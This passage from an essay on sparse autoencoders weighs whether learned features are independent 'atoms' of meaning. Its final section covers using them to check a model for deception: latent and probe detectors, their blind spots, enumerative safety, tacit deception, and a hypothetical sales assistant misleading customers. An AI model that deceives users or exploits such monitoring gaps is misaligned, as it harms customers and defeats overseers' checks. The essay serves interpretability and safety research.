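for every list of numbers v with at most 2K nonzero entries. Two texts have at most K features each, so their lists of strengths differ in at most 2K places. The condition therefore ensures that different lists give different vectors.

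Suppose that a rival dictionary satisfies the same conditions with M′ directions, at most K′ of them active at once, and reproduces every f(x) exactly. If the features are "K-rich", which I explain below, K′ is at least K. If M′ = M and K′ = K, the rival is the same dictionary with its entries in a different order. If M′ is less than M, K′ is at least 2K. For example, if the original dictionary has 1,000 features with at most 10 active per text, a dictionary of 999 directions would need at least 20 of them for some text. This result goes further than Hu and colleagues' guarantee, which covered only the decompositions within one given dictionary.

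The proof is easiest to follow for K = 2. Texts with the features "tennis" and "French" fill a plane. A rival set of directions, used two at a time, gives only finitely many planes. Finitely many other planes can't cover this one, so it must be one of the rival set's planes. The same is true of the plane for "tennis" and "England". These two planes meet in a line, the tennis direction. Two of the rival set's planes can meet in a line only along one of its directions, so the rival set also contains the tennis direction.

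### What K-richness assumes

Features are K-rich if, for every set of K features, there are texts with exactly those features, in proportions so varied that no finite number of smaller spaces could contain them all. The largest dictionary in the experiments has 131,072 latents with up to 128 active, which gives about 10⁴³⁹ such sets.

If red excludes blue, no text has both features, so the richness condition fails. It also fails if "short" implies "starts with S", because no text has the first feature without the second. When there are far more features than K, richness implies that any group of up to K features is logically independent. The uniqueness theorem therefore assumes much of what Wittgenstein assumed in the *Tractatus* and later gave up.

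The case where K is 1 is an odd exception, because richness then requires nothing of pairs. Earlier we described eight colours in two ways, with one latent each or with the three independent propositions A, B and C. Seven directions, one for each colour except black, can describe any of the colours with at most one active latent, and they are 1-rich. The directions A, B and C are not 3-rich, because with fixed strengths only one vector contains all three. By this criterion, the atoms are the ordinary colours, which exclude one another.

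The condition on proportions also matters. Composite latents such as "red square" represented a coloured shape with one latent instead of two, which the theorem rules out for rich features. This was possible because the strengths of colour and shape never varied. A single "red square" latent can reproduce only vectors along one line, so it fails when some objects are strongly red and only slightly square.

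We can drop much of this if we compare only dictionaries of the same size and sparsity. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, use a weaker condition, the singleton intersection property. It holds if, for each feature, all the sets of co-occurring features that contain it have no other feature in common.

Three colours and three shapes satisfy this condition. Red occurs with squares, circles and triangles, and those three sets share only red. If the six directions are linearly independent, 16 objects of each of the nine kinds, all with different proportions of colour to shape, are enough to determine the dictionary up to order and scale, even though no object is both red and blue. But every set that contains "short" also contains "starts with S", so the sets for "short" always share two features. The dictionary can therefore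 be unique when some features exclude each other, in cases where it would not be if one feature implied another.

### What a dictionary keeps when it is too small

Real dictionaries are probably much too small to hold every feature, and they only approximate the activations. Peng and colleagues argue that a small dictionary mainly keeps the most common atoms rather than blends, for the same reason that "tree" is a more useful word than "sidewalktree". Someone who has only "sidewalktree" needs a second word to describe a tree without a sidewalk.

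This works only if the tree and the sidewalk each sometimes appear without the other. If the sidewalk never appears without the tree, one word is enough for each view, either "tree" or "sidewalktree". The absorbed code for "starts with S" and "short" works the same way, because "short" always starts with S.

Their recovery theorem makes the idea precise. Let pᵢ be the share of texts in which feature i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all features except the m most common. Take any dictionary of size m whose squared error is within a constant factor of the best possible. It contains a latent that closely matches feature i, both in direction and in when it fires, if

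pᵢ ≥ C·T(m)

As m grows, T(m) shrinks and more features pass the test. So larger dictionaries should keep the common features of smaller ones and add rarer ones.

The theorem assumes that every text has exactly K features and that their strengths vary over the whole range from 0 to 1. It also assumes that whenever one feature is active, any other has at least some fixed chance ρ > 0 of being inactive. The theorem therefore allows red to exclude blue, which makes that chance 1, but it doesn't apply if "short" implies "starts with S", which makes the chance 0. The proof, in the appendix, intersects sets of features, much as Garfinkle and Hillar's condition does.

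The theorem's guarantee is very weak. C doesn't depend on m or M, but it depends on K, and the constants in the published proof make C larger than 10¹⁹⁰ even for K = 8. Since pᵢ is at most 1, all the omitted features together would have to occur in fewer than one text in 10¹⁹⁰. For any real corpus, the dictionary therefore can't omit any feature that occurs.

Peng and colleagues say the bound isn't tight, and their simulations support this. They trained SAEs on artificial data with 4,096 features in 512 dimensions, eight active at a time. In their central setting, 94% to 96% of the latents at each size fired on nearly the same inputs as some latent in every larger SAE. So the case for the recovery principle depends much more on simulations and experiments than on the theorem.

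### A parent with two exclusive children

A separate theorem covers hierarchies. It assumes that features come in families of one parent and two children, with exactly one child active when the parent is active and neither active otherwise. For "pet", "cat" and "dog", this leaves only three of the eight rows of the truth table: no pet, a cat, or a dog. Peng and colleagues say that the theorem can be generalised to more children.

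"Pet" is then true exactly when "cat or dog" is true. In the *Tractatus*, that would make it a compound of the other two, so it couldn't be elementary. Here it still counts as an atom, because it has its own direction and its strength can vary separately from the child feature's.

The theorem guarantees that a large enough dictionary has latents that fire at nearly the right times for the parent and both children. It doesn't guarantee their directions. To see why, let the parent have strength s and direction p, and the child strength t and direction c. For any number λ,

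sp + tc = (s + λt)p + t(c − λp)

The right-hand side is another dictionary, in which the parent's strength is s + λt and the child's direction is c − λp. If λ is zero or more, both latents fire on exactly the same texts as before. With λ = 1, "short" becomes 2p + (c − p), and the new child direction has a cosine of only 0.71 with the old one. Someone who added this direction to an activation to make it more like "short" would also subtract "starts with S".

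Negative values of λ give absorption, and λ = −1 is the fully absorbed code. The theorem rules this out with the assumption that the child is sometimes much stronger than the parent. For example, if s = 0.2 and t = 0.9, then λ = −1 would make the parent's strength −0.7, which the postulate forbids.

In the toy data that first showed absorption, the child was at most slightly stronger than the parent, and usually the two were equal. I'm not sure which assumption is closer to real spelling features. A word either starts with S or doesn't, but a model may still represent this more strongly for some words than for others.

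### Three predictions on embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. They trained SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents, on the vectors of about 90 million texts.

The first prediction is that many latents in a small dictionary should have a match in every larger one. The researchers paired latents one to one and required a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 between their directions. Of the 4,096 latents in one Gemini dictionary, 72.6% had a match in all five larger dictionaries, compared with 69.4% for Nemotron. Comparing the texts on which latents fire, instead of their directions, gave 59.7% for Gemini and 66.4% for Nemotron. Latents that fired more often were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts, though this was less clear in the smallest dictionaries.

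Retraining with a different random seed gives a useful comparison:

| Latents in the Gemini dictionary | Matched in a second run of the same size | Matched in every larger dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% |

At 32,768 latents, a latent was nearly as likely to have a match in both larger dictionaries as in a second run of the same size. Much of the disagreement at that size may therefore come from the randomness of training rather than from larger dictionaries using different concepts. Still, about half the latents had no match in either test. The theory allows this because its guarantees don't cover rare features, but it also predicts no specific figure, so results of 70% or 50% can neither confirm nor refute it.

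The second prediction is that dictionaries trained on different datasets should share the features that are common in both datasets. For dictionaries with 16,384 latents, 26% to 59% of directions matched, depending on the pair of datasets. For comparison, the same test was run on principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most. At most 15% of PCA directions matched, and for most pairs hardly any did.

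Eight of the ten pairs of training sets shared some data, so some agreement is expected. But the PCA directions came from the same sets and matched far less, which is good evidence that sparse dictionaries depend less on the particular data than PCA does. PCA is easy to beat, though, because it forces all its directions to be at right angles to each other.

For the third prediction, that large dictionaries recover parents and children together, they used the spelling of words, the countries and continents of cities, and the biological classification of species. At every level of all three hierarchies, the best single latent for a category was on average most accurate in one of the two largest dictionaries. Some parents even disappeared and came back. The table shows how often the Gemini latent for "starts with A" fired on words with three longer prefixes:

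| Latents | Active per text | Words in "ab" | Words in "ap" | Words in "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The largest dictionary had 128 active latents per text, four times as many as the smaller ones. When Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller dictionaries 128 too, the dip disappeared, so what looked like absorption going away with size may instead reflect the number of active latents. They conclude that feature splitting may be mainly a result of allowing too few active latents.

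### Molecules, and the right number of active latents

They call a latent that blends several atoms a molecule. Suppose a dictionary has only one latent for pets. The best direction is a blend of "pet" with a little "cat" and "dog", and it fires on every pet. With two latents, the best directions are "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog", and no latent fires on every pet. With three, each atom can have its own latent. In the dictionary with 2,048 latents, the latent for "ab" was roughly 0.85 of the "ab" direction from the largest dictionary plus 0.36 of its "a" direction, which fits the two-latent case.

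The last step depends on more than size. A third latent helps only if the strengths vary separately, as when one text is mostly about pets and barely about dogs while another is all about dogs, and only if the dictionary is allowed to use two latents at once. If the strengths are fixed, the two molecules already reconstruct every cat and dog perfectly with one active latent each, so a third latent wouldn't help.

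In *Sparse but Wrong*, David Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso studied what happens when an SAE's L0 doesn't match the average number of active features. They made artificial data with five features, two of them active on average, and started an SAE from the correct directions with an L0 of 1.8 instead of 2. Training moved the SAE away from those directions, and its latents mixed in positively and negatively correlated features, as in feature hedging. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect the same in language, where a latent for French poetry might include a small negative component of a Harry Potter feature.

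An SAE can lower its reconstruction error by making these mistakes. In a larger test with 50 features, 11 active on average, an SAE limited to 5 active latents had an error of 2.73. The true directions had an error of 4.88 under the same limit, so choosing the dictionary with the lower error would mean rejecting the correct one. Setting L0 too high also caused mixing, but many latents were still correct, whereas setting it too low affected all of them.

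To find the right L0 without knowing the features, they measured how similar the latents' directions are on average. In the toy data, the similarity was lowest at the true L0. In Gemma-2-2B and a small Llama model, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and small groups of latents also worked best as classifiers around that value. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. The measure is better at ruling out bad values than at finding the best one, because the similarity can be nearly constant over a wide range of L0.

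It also assumes that correct directions hardly overlap. The directions for days of the week may overlap for good reason, since neighbouring days lie close together on the circle. There may not be a single correct L0 either. At an L0 of 750, some of Gemma's latents seemed to become purer while others became more mixed. The recovery theorem, by contrast, assumes that every text has exactly K features, with the same K for dictionaries of every size.

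The experiments give another reason to doubt that one K suits dictionaries of every size. When Peng and colleagues raised K to 128 for the dictionaries with 4,096 latents, the share of latents that persisted in all larger dictionaries fell from 73% to 59% for Gemini and from 69% to 64% for Nemotron. So the change that brought back the parent features also made small dictionaries less like large ones. *Sparse but Wrong* suggests that a dictionary with room for only the most common features should also have fewer of them active at once, which may explain the drop.

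The evidence for molecules also has a problem. Peng and colleagues use the latents of their largest dictionary as stand-ins for atoms, so by construction none of those latents can turn out to be a molecule. Leask and colleagues had done the reverse, breaking latents from a large dictionary, such as the one for Einstein, into more general parts like those in smaller dictionaries. Both kinds of description can be arithmetically accurate.

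Peng and colleagues propose a test. They think the SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet were too sparse, and that the latents for the Golden Gate Bridge, Alcatraz and the Presidio have similar directions because each contains a San Francisco atom. With enough active latents, San Francisco should get its own latent, and the directions of the other three should become less similar. Their own dictionaries behaved this way for prefixes beginning with A, where the typical cosine between latents fell from 0.144 at 32,768 latents to 0.008 at 131,072, though the number of active latents also doubled.

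### Atoms that imply one another

Even if the theory is right and the largest Gemini dictionary contains mostly atoms, those atoms are not independent. Peng and colleagues looked for pairs in which one latent is usually active whenever another is, and found 114,762 parent-child pairs, or nearly one for every latent. For example, "food" is the parent of "potatoes", which is the parent of "hash browns", and a similar chain runs from "music" through "jazz" to "John Coltrane".

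These are statistical links, and most may not be strict implications. For a pair to be listed, a cautious estimate had to show the parent active in at least 70% of the texts where the child was active, and at least five times as often in those texts as in texts generally. The child could be active in at most half of the parent's texts. Two statistically independent latents would fail the five-times requirement. But only about one in 75,000 of the dictionary's roughly 8.6 billion pairs of latents is on the list, and other thresholds could have been chosen.

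So "atomic" here means belonging to the most economical dictionary, and a feature can belong to it while implying or excluding other features. Peng and colleagues compare their atoms to the Swadesh list, which linguists use for concepts that have a word in essentially every language, and their examples include "red" and "green". They also suggest that different models may share the same atoms. About 11,000 latents in the largest Gemini dictionary, or 8%, had a counterpart in the Nemotron dictionary with a similar firing pattern (a correlation of at least 0.7).

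The experiments provide much less evidence about exclusion than about implication. An embedding model makes one vector for a whole text, and a text can name both Monday and Tuesday, which a single token can't, so features of whole texts rarely have to exclude one another. Peng and colleagues say a natural next step is to repeat their tests on other representations, such as the activations inside a language model.

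## The word "growing" in Moby-Dick: do features add up to word meanings?

Peng and colleagues call features atomic if they belong to the most economical dictionary for a model's vectors. In philosophy and linguistics, an atom of meaning is usually a part of a word's meaning, as "unmarried" and "man" might be parts of the meaning of "bachelor". A feature can be an atom in the first sense without being one in the second. For example, a feature for "this text is from a legal document" could vary independently of every other feature and still not be part of what any word means.

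### The parts of a bachelor

An influential theory of such parts comes from Katz and Fodor (1963), in *The Structure of a Semantic Theory*. They wanted a dictionary that breaks each sense of a word into "atomic concepts". "Bachelor" has four senses: a man who has never married, someone with a first degree, a young knight who serves under another knight, and a young fur seal without a mate in the breeding season. They analyse the first as

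(Human) (Male) [who has never married]

The parts in round brackets are semantic markers, which recur throughout the vocabulary. The analyses of "bull" and "cow", for instance, differ only in that "bull" has (Male) and "cow" has (Female). The part in square brackets is a distinguisher, which covers whatever is specific to the word. (Male) and (Female) exclude each other, so even in this theory the atoms of meaning aren't logically independent.

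Katz and Fodor chose their markers partly for economy, and would stop adding them once the gain in precision no longer justified the added complexity. They made (Young) a marker so that their analysis would rule out the young-knight sense of "bachelor" in "The old bachelor finally died," as any listener does. Katz often compared this kind of analysis to chemistry, as Begley shows in a history of the analogy. Wittgenstein had rejected that comparison decades earlier.

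SAEs have revived the idea. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, calls the new version the feature composition view. On this view, a model's vector for "king" might combine features such as masculine, royal, leader and head of a family. Context could add or remove features, so in "Edith got a toy lion for her birthday", the vector for "lion" might lose ferocious and large and gain cuddly and soft.

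### Four latents for "growing"

An SAE rebuilds each activation by adding up latents, but Grindrod uses an analogy to argue that this doesn't show that features add up to word meanings. Suppose we print every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten strips. Many strips will be identical, so we can use the same strip to rebuild several words. "Bank" and "bell" might share their first strip, but we would learn nothing from this about what either word means, only about how they are printed.

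Philosophers distinguish the vehicle of a representation, the internal pattern, from its content, what the pattern represents. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use "feature" for both. A good reconstruction shows that the vehicle has parts, but the content need not have matching ones. In the earlier example of eight colours, two dictionaries both rebuilt every vector perfectly, but red had no parts in one of them.

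Unlike the strips of paper, many latents respond to something recognisable, so we can check whether they look like parts of a word's meaning. Grindrod does this for "growing" in the sentence of *Moby-Dick* that begins "Whenever I find myself growing grim about the mouth". In the dictionary of 4,096 latents that Bricken and colleagues published, only four latents are noticeably active on this word:

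| What the latent responds to, according to its human label | Activation, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|
| "grow" and "grown" | 45.44% |
| Words that predict "me", "myself" or "I" (marked as uncertain) | 15.02% |
| Words ending in "-ing" | 12.43% |
| Verbs to do with the body | 8.29% |

The percentages measure how strongly the latents fire, so they aren't shares of the word's meaning and needn't add up to 100.

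The list captures quite a lot about the word's role in the sentence. It has the verb and its ending, it fits the fact that the narrator is talking about himself, and the last latent fits the mention of a mouth. (An automatic label describes that latent as responding to physical effort, but Grindrod found that its strongest examples were phrases like "his knees flexed".)

The list is disappointing as an analysis of meaning, though. Nearly all of the meaning of "growing" is in the first latent, which stands for the word "grow" itself and corresponds to what Katz and Fodor call the distinguisher. The other three latents describe the word's ending and its surroundings, and they would fit "turning" in "I find myself turning grim about the mouth" about as well. No latent stands for "becoming", which is what "growing" means here, since nothing is getting larger.

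Grindrod chose this example because it was unusually clean, and says that other words often activate more latents, some of which are hard to interpret as part of the word's meaning. The example also comes from a model with only one layer, but a random sample of 25 latents from Gemma-2-2B looks no more like a list of basic meanings. It includes latents for salt, roofing materials, air conditioning, video compression standards and the code keyword "namespace". Matryoshka SAEs are supposed to put their most general latents first, but a sample from the first group included one for error handling in a particular kind of compiler.

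These samples are small, and the labels were generated automatically and are sometimes wrong. Still, the largest dictionaries have many more latents than English has words, so there is little need to build word meanings from a few shared parts. Sparsity can also favour composite latents, such as one for "red square". As Chalmers noted, some latents don't stand for concepts at all.

### Red without colour

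Fodor later turned against the theory he had developed with Katz. One of his objections, which he called the residuum problem, is about what remains of a meaning when we remove a part. If we take "unmarried" away from "bachelor", we are left with "man", which is a meaning in its own right. "Red" seems to contain "coloured" in the same way, since everything red is coloured. But if we take "coloured" away from "red", the remainder would have to be whatever distinguishes red from the other colours, and nothing could have that without being red, and therefore coloured. So the remainder is already enough to give the meaning of "red", and "coloured" was not needed as a part.

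The problem arises because one feature implies another. If the parts of a meaning are logically independent, we can remove any one of them and the rest can still occur without it. We can remove "unmarried" from "bachelor" this way, because a man can be married or unmarried. But if we remove "coloured" from "red", whatever is left can't occur without "coloured". The same is true if we remove "animal" from "dog".

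A dictionary can hide this problem. Suppose a model represents "coloured" as (2, 0) and "red" as (2, 1). An SAE can have one latent for (2, 0) and another for the difference, (0, 1), which add up to "red". The second latent fires only on red things, so anyone who labels it from its examples will call it "red". The vector has two parts, but the label "red" already implies "coloured".

Carnap's meaning postulates could avoid this problem, because they let us state that everything red is coloured without making "coloured" a part of "red". But if we accept this for "red", we can no longer infer from an implication between two features that one is a part of the other. This matters for the more than 100,000 parent-child pairs that Peng and colleagues found, since "potatoes" may imply "food" without containing it.

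Grindrod adds a version of the problem for features that come in degrees. If "king" contains a certain amount of royal, it's unclear what half that amount would mean, and Grindrod leaves the question open. A feature's strength might measure how confident the model is, or how prominent the topic is in the text. That would make sense of half-strength, but strength would then not be an ingredient of the meaning, since "probably royal" expresses confidence rather than a kind of royalty.

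### The best case for decomposition

Grindrod suggests that the view could also be helped by allowing features to be present to different degrees. Philosophers have found very few convincing definitions beyond those of "bachelor" and "vixen", perhaps because they assumed that each part of a meaning is either present or absent. If a word's meaning is instead shifted a little towards each of thousands of features, a language model could capture it even though no short definition would.

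The other reply concerns how we find the parts. W. V. Quine argued that nobody can say, without circular reasoning, which truths hold by meaning alone, and that unless we can, we can't say what belongs in a definition. Noam Chomsky answered that this is an empirical question, and a defender of decomposition could say that SAEs now provide the evidence.

This second reply seems weaker to me, because SAEs learn from text that mixes facts about meaning with facts about the world. In the Gemini dictionary, "jazz" is a parent of "John Coltrane", but someone can know who Coltrane was without knowing what he played. Katz and Fodor also worried about this boundary between meaning and world knowledge. We understand "alligator shoes" and "horse shoes" differently because we know that horses wear shoes and alligators don't. They left such knowledge out of their theory because the theory would otherwise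 have to include everything speakers know about the world, but an SAE has no comparable way to leave it out.

The degrees reply is harder to assess, because with enough features at any strengths we choose, we can approximate almost any vector. Testing it therefore requires a prediction that could fail. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested a natural one. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so adding "yellow" should leave the latents for "shovel" active and activate some more for "yellow". Sufficiently wide SAEs did this on artificial data.

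Bolik and colleagues then gave a small Gemma model prompts such as "This is a shovel" and added as many as five adjectives, one at a time. Across 200 sequences, they recorded which latents were active on the noun. Some of the noun's original latents switched off, and the changes in the active set didn't match people's judgements of how much the concept had changed. They conclude that, outside idealised settings, latents don't simply accumulate as concepts are combined.

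This counts against the simplest form of decomposition, in which each part is either present or absent. It is weaker evidence against the version in which parts can be present to different degrees, because a latent that drops just below its threshold counts as lost. An SAE might also replace a general latent with a more specific one, as in absorption, even if the model itself still represents the shovel in the same way.

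Bolik and colleagues also found that the overlap between two words' active latents was almost unrelated to typicality, such as people's sense that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. But I don't think decomposition has to predict typicality because, as Fodor argued, typicality doesn't combine the way meanings do. A goldfish is a typical pet fish, but it isn't a typical pet or a typical fish.

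A theory of word parts must also explain how context selects a sense. "Light" can describe colour or weight, but in "light enough to carry" only weight makes sense. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) report in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* that the deeper layers of language models help separate such senses, as does attention, which passes information between words. But SAEs designed for better reconstruction and sparsity did not necessarily produce latents with a single meaning. So we can't tell from the usual measures of a good dictionary whether it has found the right units of meaning.

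### Atomism without independence

Fodor came to defend atomism, the view that a unit has its meaning regardless of what else has meaning. Grindrod thinks SAEs fit atomism better than they fit decomposition, because they produce a list of latents, each with its own label and no stated relations to the others.

Atomism in this sense doesn't require logical independence. Suppose a control panel has one lamp that lights up below 0°C and another that lights up above 30°C. The two lamps can never be on together, but removing one doesn't change what the other means. If we add a third lamp for temperatures above 20°C, the 30°C lamp implies it, but we can still understand either lamp without the other. The exclusion and the implication come from facts about temperature. An atomist can explain red and green in the same way, since what makes "red" mean red is its connection to red things. So Wittgenstein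 did not refute atomism about meaning when he gave up independent propositions.

An atomist could accommodate absorption, though it looks like a harder case. The latent for "starts with S" skips "short" because another latent covers that word. In a smaller dictionary, the "starts with S" latent might detect "short" too. So what a latent detects depends on which other latents the SAE learns during training. Once training is over, though, what the latent detects is fixed, and an atomist could accept "starts with S, except for 'short'" as its meaning.

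Atomists still have to explain what connects a latent to its meaning. Williams and colleagues list several candidates, including the latent's relations to inputs, to outputs and to other internal patterns. Its relation to inputs is probably not enough by itself, because a latent can fire at the right times without affecting anything the model does. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) discusses a stricter condition from Freiesleben, which says that a part of a model represents a concept only if it is active along with the concept and plays the concept's role.

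### Meaning from neighbours

Holists think that a word's meaning depends partly on its relations to many other words. Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024) argue in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning* that language models embody this view, because they place words with similar uses close together. Fodor and Ernest Lepore had objected that holism makes meaning unstable. If every word's meaning depends on every other word's, they argued, learning one new word changes them all, and no two people ever mean the same thing.

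Grindrod and colleagues reply that a word's nearest neighbours matter, not its exact position. To test this, they built a simple model from Gertrude Stein's novel *The Making of Americans* (about 522,000 words), then added a Hemingway story of under 1,500 words. Every similarity score for "know" changed slightly, but its nine nearest neighbours stayed in the same order. "Glass", which Stein uses twice and Hemingway five times, moved from near "chandeliers" and "prisms" to near "saucer" and "waiter".

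They repeated the test with 143 million words of Wikipedia, to which they added the whole *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*. The neighbours of "can" hardly changed. "Atomism" went from 9 uses to 671, yet seven of its ten nearest neighbours stayed on the list. (Some change would be likely anyway, because this kind of model comes out differently each time it is trained.)

This is a good answer to the instability objection, but it doesn't show that relations *create* meaning. If "know" and "understand" each had a fixed meaning of their own, we would also expect them to remain neighbours. Closeness also leaves out some important relations. The nearest neighbours of "can" are "could", "must" and "will", which differ from it in meaning. "Red" and "green" would probably be close too, since people use them in similar sentences, but closeness doesn't show that the colours exclude each other. Wittgenstein's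 comparison with a ruler described a holism of exclusions, which a network of similarities doesn't capture.

Grindrod (2026) proposes adding features to this network alongside words. The difficulty is that features are directions, and there is always another direction between any two, so if every direction counted, no feature would have a nearest neighbour. Grindrod replies that most of the directions in between mean nothing, since there is no concept halfway between salt and air conditioning. That seems right for this pair but not for all features, because "weekend" lies between Saturday and Sunday. Grindrod allows that meaning may be continuous in places.

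Grammatical number is a smaller case in which relations do seem to matter. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) treat latents as getting their meaning from the causal chains from prompt to output. They studied how Pythia-70M chooses between "is" and "are" after phrases like "the men in the park". Removing the plural latents from "men" made the model choose singular verbs, and adding them to a singular noun made it choose plural ones. Singular latents had less effect, and the results were similar in two larger models. Some other latents fired on plural nouns but did not affect the verb.

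Solinsky and Pakhomov infer that the model mainly marks the plural and treats a noun without the mark as singular. If so, "singular" and "plural" exclude each other without any rule, because a mark can't be both present and absent. But the absence of a mark can mean "singular" only in a system where its presence means "plural". This kind of meaning depends on another unit, as holists claim, but only on one, not the whole vocabulary.

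## Checking a model for deception: what is lost without independent atoms

A latent can be useful even if nobody knows what gives it its meaning. Suppose a company is about to release a language model and wants to know whether the model deceives its users. The company has trained a large SAE on one of the model's layers, and one latent has the label "deception". The company might use this dictionary in four ways, each of which needs something different from it:

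| Use | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Flagging deceptive conversations with one latent | High recall: the latent fires in nearly every deceptive case |
| Concluding that the model has no feature of some dangerous kind | Completeness: the dictionary leaves nothing out |
| Turning deception down and leaving the rest alone | Interventional independence: one feature can change while the others stay fixed |
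| Explaining a deceptive answer as a sum of contributions from latents | Stability: an equally good dictionary would give much the same explanation |

Only interventional independence is among the five senses of "independent" in the first section, but implications between features can cause problems for the other uses too.

### Flagging lies with one latent

The simplest check is to run the model on many conversations and flag those in which the "deception" latent fires. This works only if the latent fires on nearly every lie. One reason it might not is absorption, in which a general latent stops firing on cases that a narrower latent covers. The usual alternative is a linear probe trained on labelled examples.

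In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence was grammatical or whether a headline came from the front page. They used Gemma-2-9B's activations at the last token of each text. For the SAE probes, they picked up to 128 latents whose average values differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, and trained a simple classifier on them. The competing methods, which included logistic regression and small neural networks, used the raw activations.

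They then imitated someone who picks the best method for each task using one set of examples and applies it to another. Adding SAE probes to the available methods slightly lowered the average score. SAE probes also didn't help on average when there were few training examples, when one answer was much rarer than the other, or when some of the training labels were wrong. SAE probes beat the other methods on only 2.2% of the datasets.

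A probe that reads only the last token may miss a lie that runs over several sentences. When Kantamneni and colleagues used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, SAE probes beat the competing methods on 19.6% of datasets. That figure fell to 8.7% once the competing methods could also use the whole text.

A latent's label can mislead. One latent labeled "mentions of living rooms" detected the phrase in English with an AUC of 0.99. (AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) On French translations its AUC was 0.64, and it didn't fire at all on the French for "living room". A "deception" latent might also miss lies in other languages or styles, and reading its strongest English examples wouldn't reveal the problem.

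A 2025 test by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind was closer to a check for deception. They tried to detect harmful intent in requests to a chat version of the same model. They added jailbreaks, text meant to get a model to comply, to some of the harmful requests. They also made some harmful-looking requests harmless, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. They trained the detectors on about 4,000 requests and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks that were not in the training data.

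The linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 in training and 0.999 on the unfamiliar requests. No single latent could fit the training data, but about 20 together could. These worked well on similar requests but distinctly less well on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions. On unfamiliar requests its AUC was 0.048 lower than that of a probe on the original activations, so the SAE had discarded some of the relevant information. They report that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, compared the two methods on deceptive behaviour itself, and linear probes did better there too.

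Smith and colleagues had expected the latents to do better on unfamiliar requests because they assumed that harmful intent was a fairly simple logical expression of a few "atomic" concepts, such as danger and violence. They thought a handful of latents would pick out these concepts and ignore accidents of the training data. This is close to the *Tractatus* view that every proposition is a truth-function of elementary ones. We can't tell from this result whether harmful intent has no such analysis or the SAE learned the wrong atoms, and Smith and colleagues suspect a mixture of causes.

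However, detection doesn't require independence. If ten latents each covered a different kind of lie and no two ever fired together, the rule "flag the conversation if any of them fires" would still catch every lie. A linear probe is limited in a different way, because training it requires existing examples of the deception people are worried about.

### Concluding that nothing is there

The most ambitious hope for features was that a complete list of them could show a model to be safe. *Toy Models of Superposition*, published by researchers at Anthropic in 2022, set out this hope, which became known as enumerative safety. Someone with a complete list could make claims about every feature and so rule out dangers that nobody had thought to look for.

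The 2022 proposal was to show that a model's deception features take no part in certain circuits, the connected groups of features that produce a behaviour. It didn't depend on finding that "deception" was missing from the list of features, because a model that can follow a spy novel has to represent deception somehow. But it still required a list of all the deception features.

Existing dictionaries leave things out, as the stitching experiments showed, and nobody knows how much. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports that SAEs recovered only 9% of the true features in synthetic data, where those features are known. Suppose the company thinks there is a 50% chance that its model has a particular dangerous feature, and a 9% chance that its dictionary would contain the feature if the model had it. If the company searches the dictionary and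 doesn't find the feature, the probability that the model has it falls only to about 48%. With a dictionary that had a 99% chance of containing the feature, it would fall to about 1%.

The figure for a real model could be much better or worse than 9%, and it will vary between features. SAEs tend to recover common features more easily than rare ones, so a search would probably find a feature for deception in general but might miss one for deceiving one kind of user about one kind of product.

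Lewis Smith, who also worked on the harmful-intent tests, had made a deeper objection a year earlier in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). He accepts that networks represent many things as directions, but argues that enumerative safety requires them to represent *everything* this way, and requires each direction to have a single meaning that people can understand. If either is false, a list of directions isn't a full description of the model, even if it reconstructs every activation perfectly.

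Some directions might stand for steps in an internal procedure, like the variable that counts repetitions in a computer program. Reading the texts that activate such a direction would tell us little, because the variable doesn't correspond to anything in the text. Knowledge may also have no direction of its own. Smith borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of tacit representation, in which a system behaves as if it followed a rule or had a goal, though no part of it stands for that rule or goal. When the chess program AlphaZero prefers one move to another after a long search, its reasons may not be represented anywhere in the program. Many animals pursue reproductive success through separate behaviours, none of which represents that goal.

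An AI sales assistant could deceive customers through habits it learned in training, such as leaving out drawbacks, rounding numbers up and changing the subject when asked about refunds. Each habit could have its own latent with a label that sounds harmless.

Smith shows that tacit deception is possible, but not that it is common. A model that keeps up a lie over a long conversation presumably has to represent both the lie and the truth, which should make such deception easier to find. Smith also distinguishes existence proofs from exhaustive guarantees. Features may work well for finding examples of worrying behaviour even if they can't rule it out.

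A complete list of atoms would also leave out their combinations. "The repair costs $40" and "tell the customer $60" might each be harmless alone but deceptive together. Likewise, a list of the elementary propositions in the *Tractatus* leaves out the other propositions that can be built from them.

### Turning deception down

If the company finds a deception latent, it might try to suppress it by steering, which means adding a positive or negative multiple of the latent's direction to the activations. Some side effects are logically unavoidable. For example, making a statement a flattering lie also makes it a lie, and making an answer more honest also makes it less dishonest. The company only needs steering to leave everything else unchanged.

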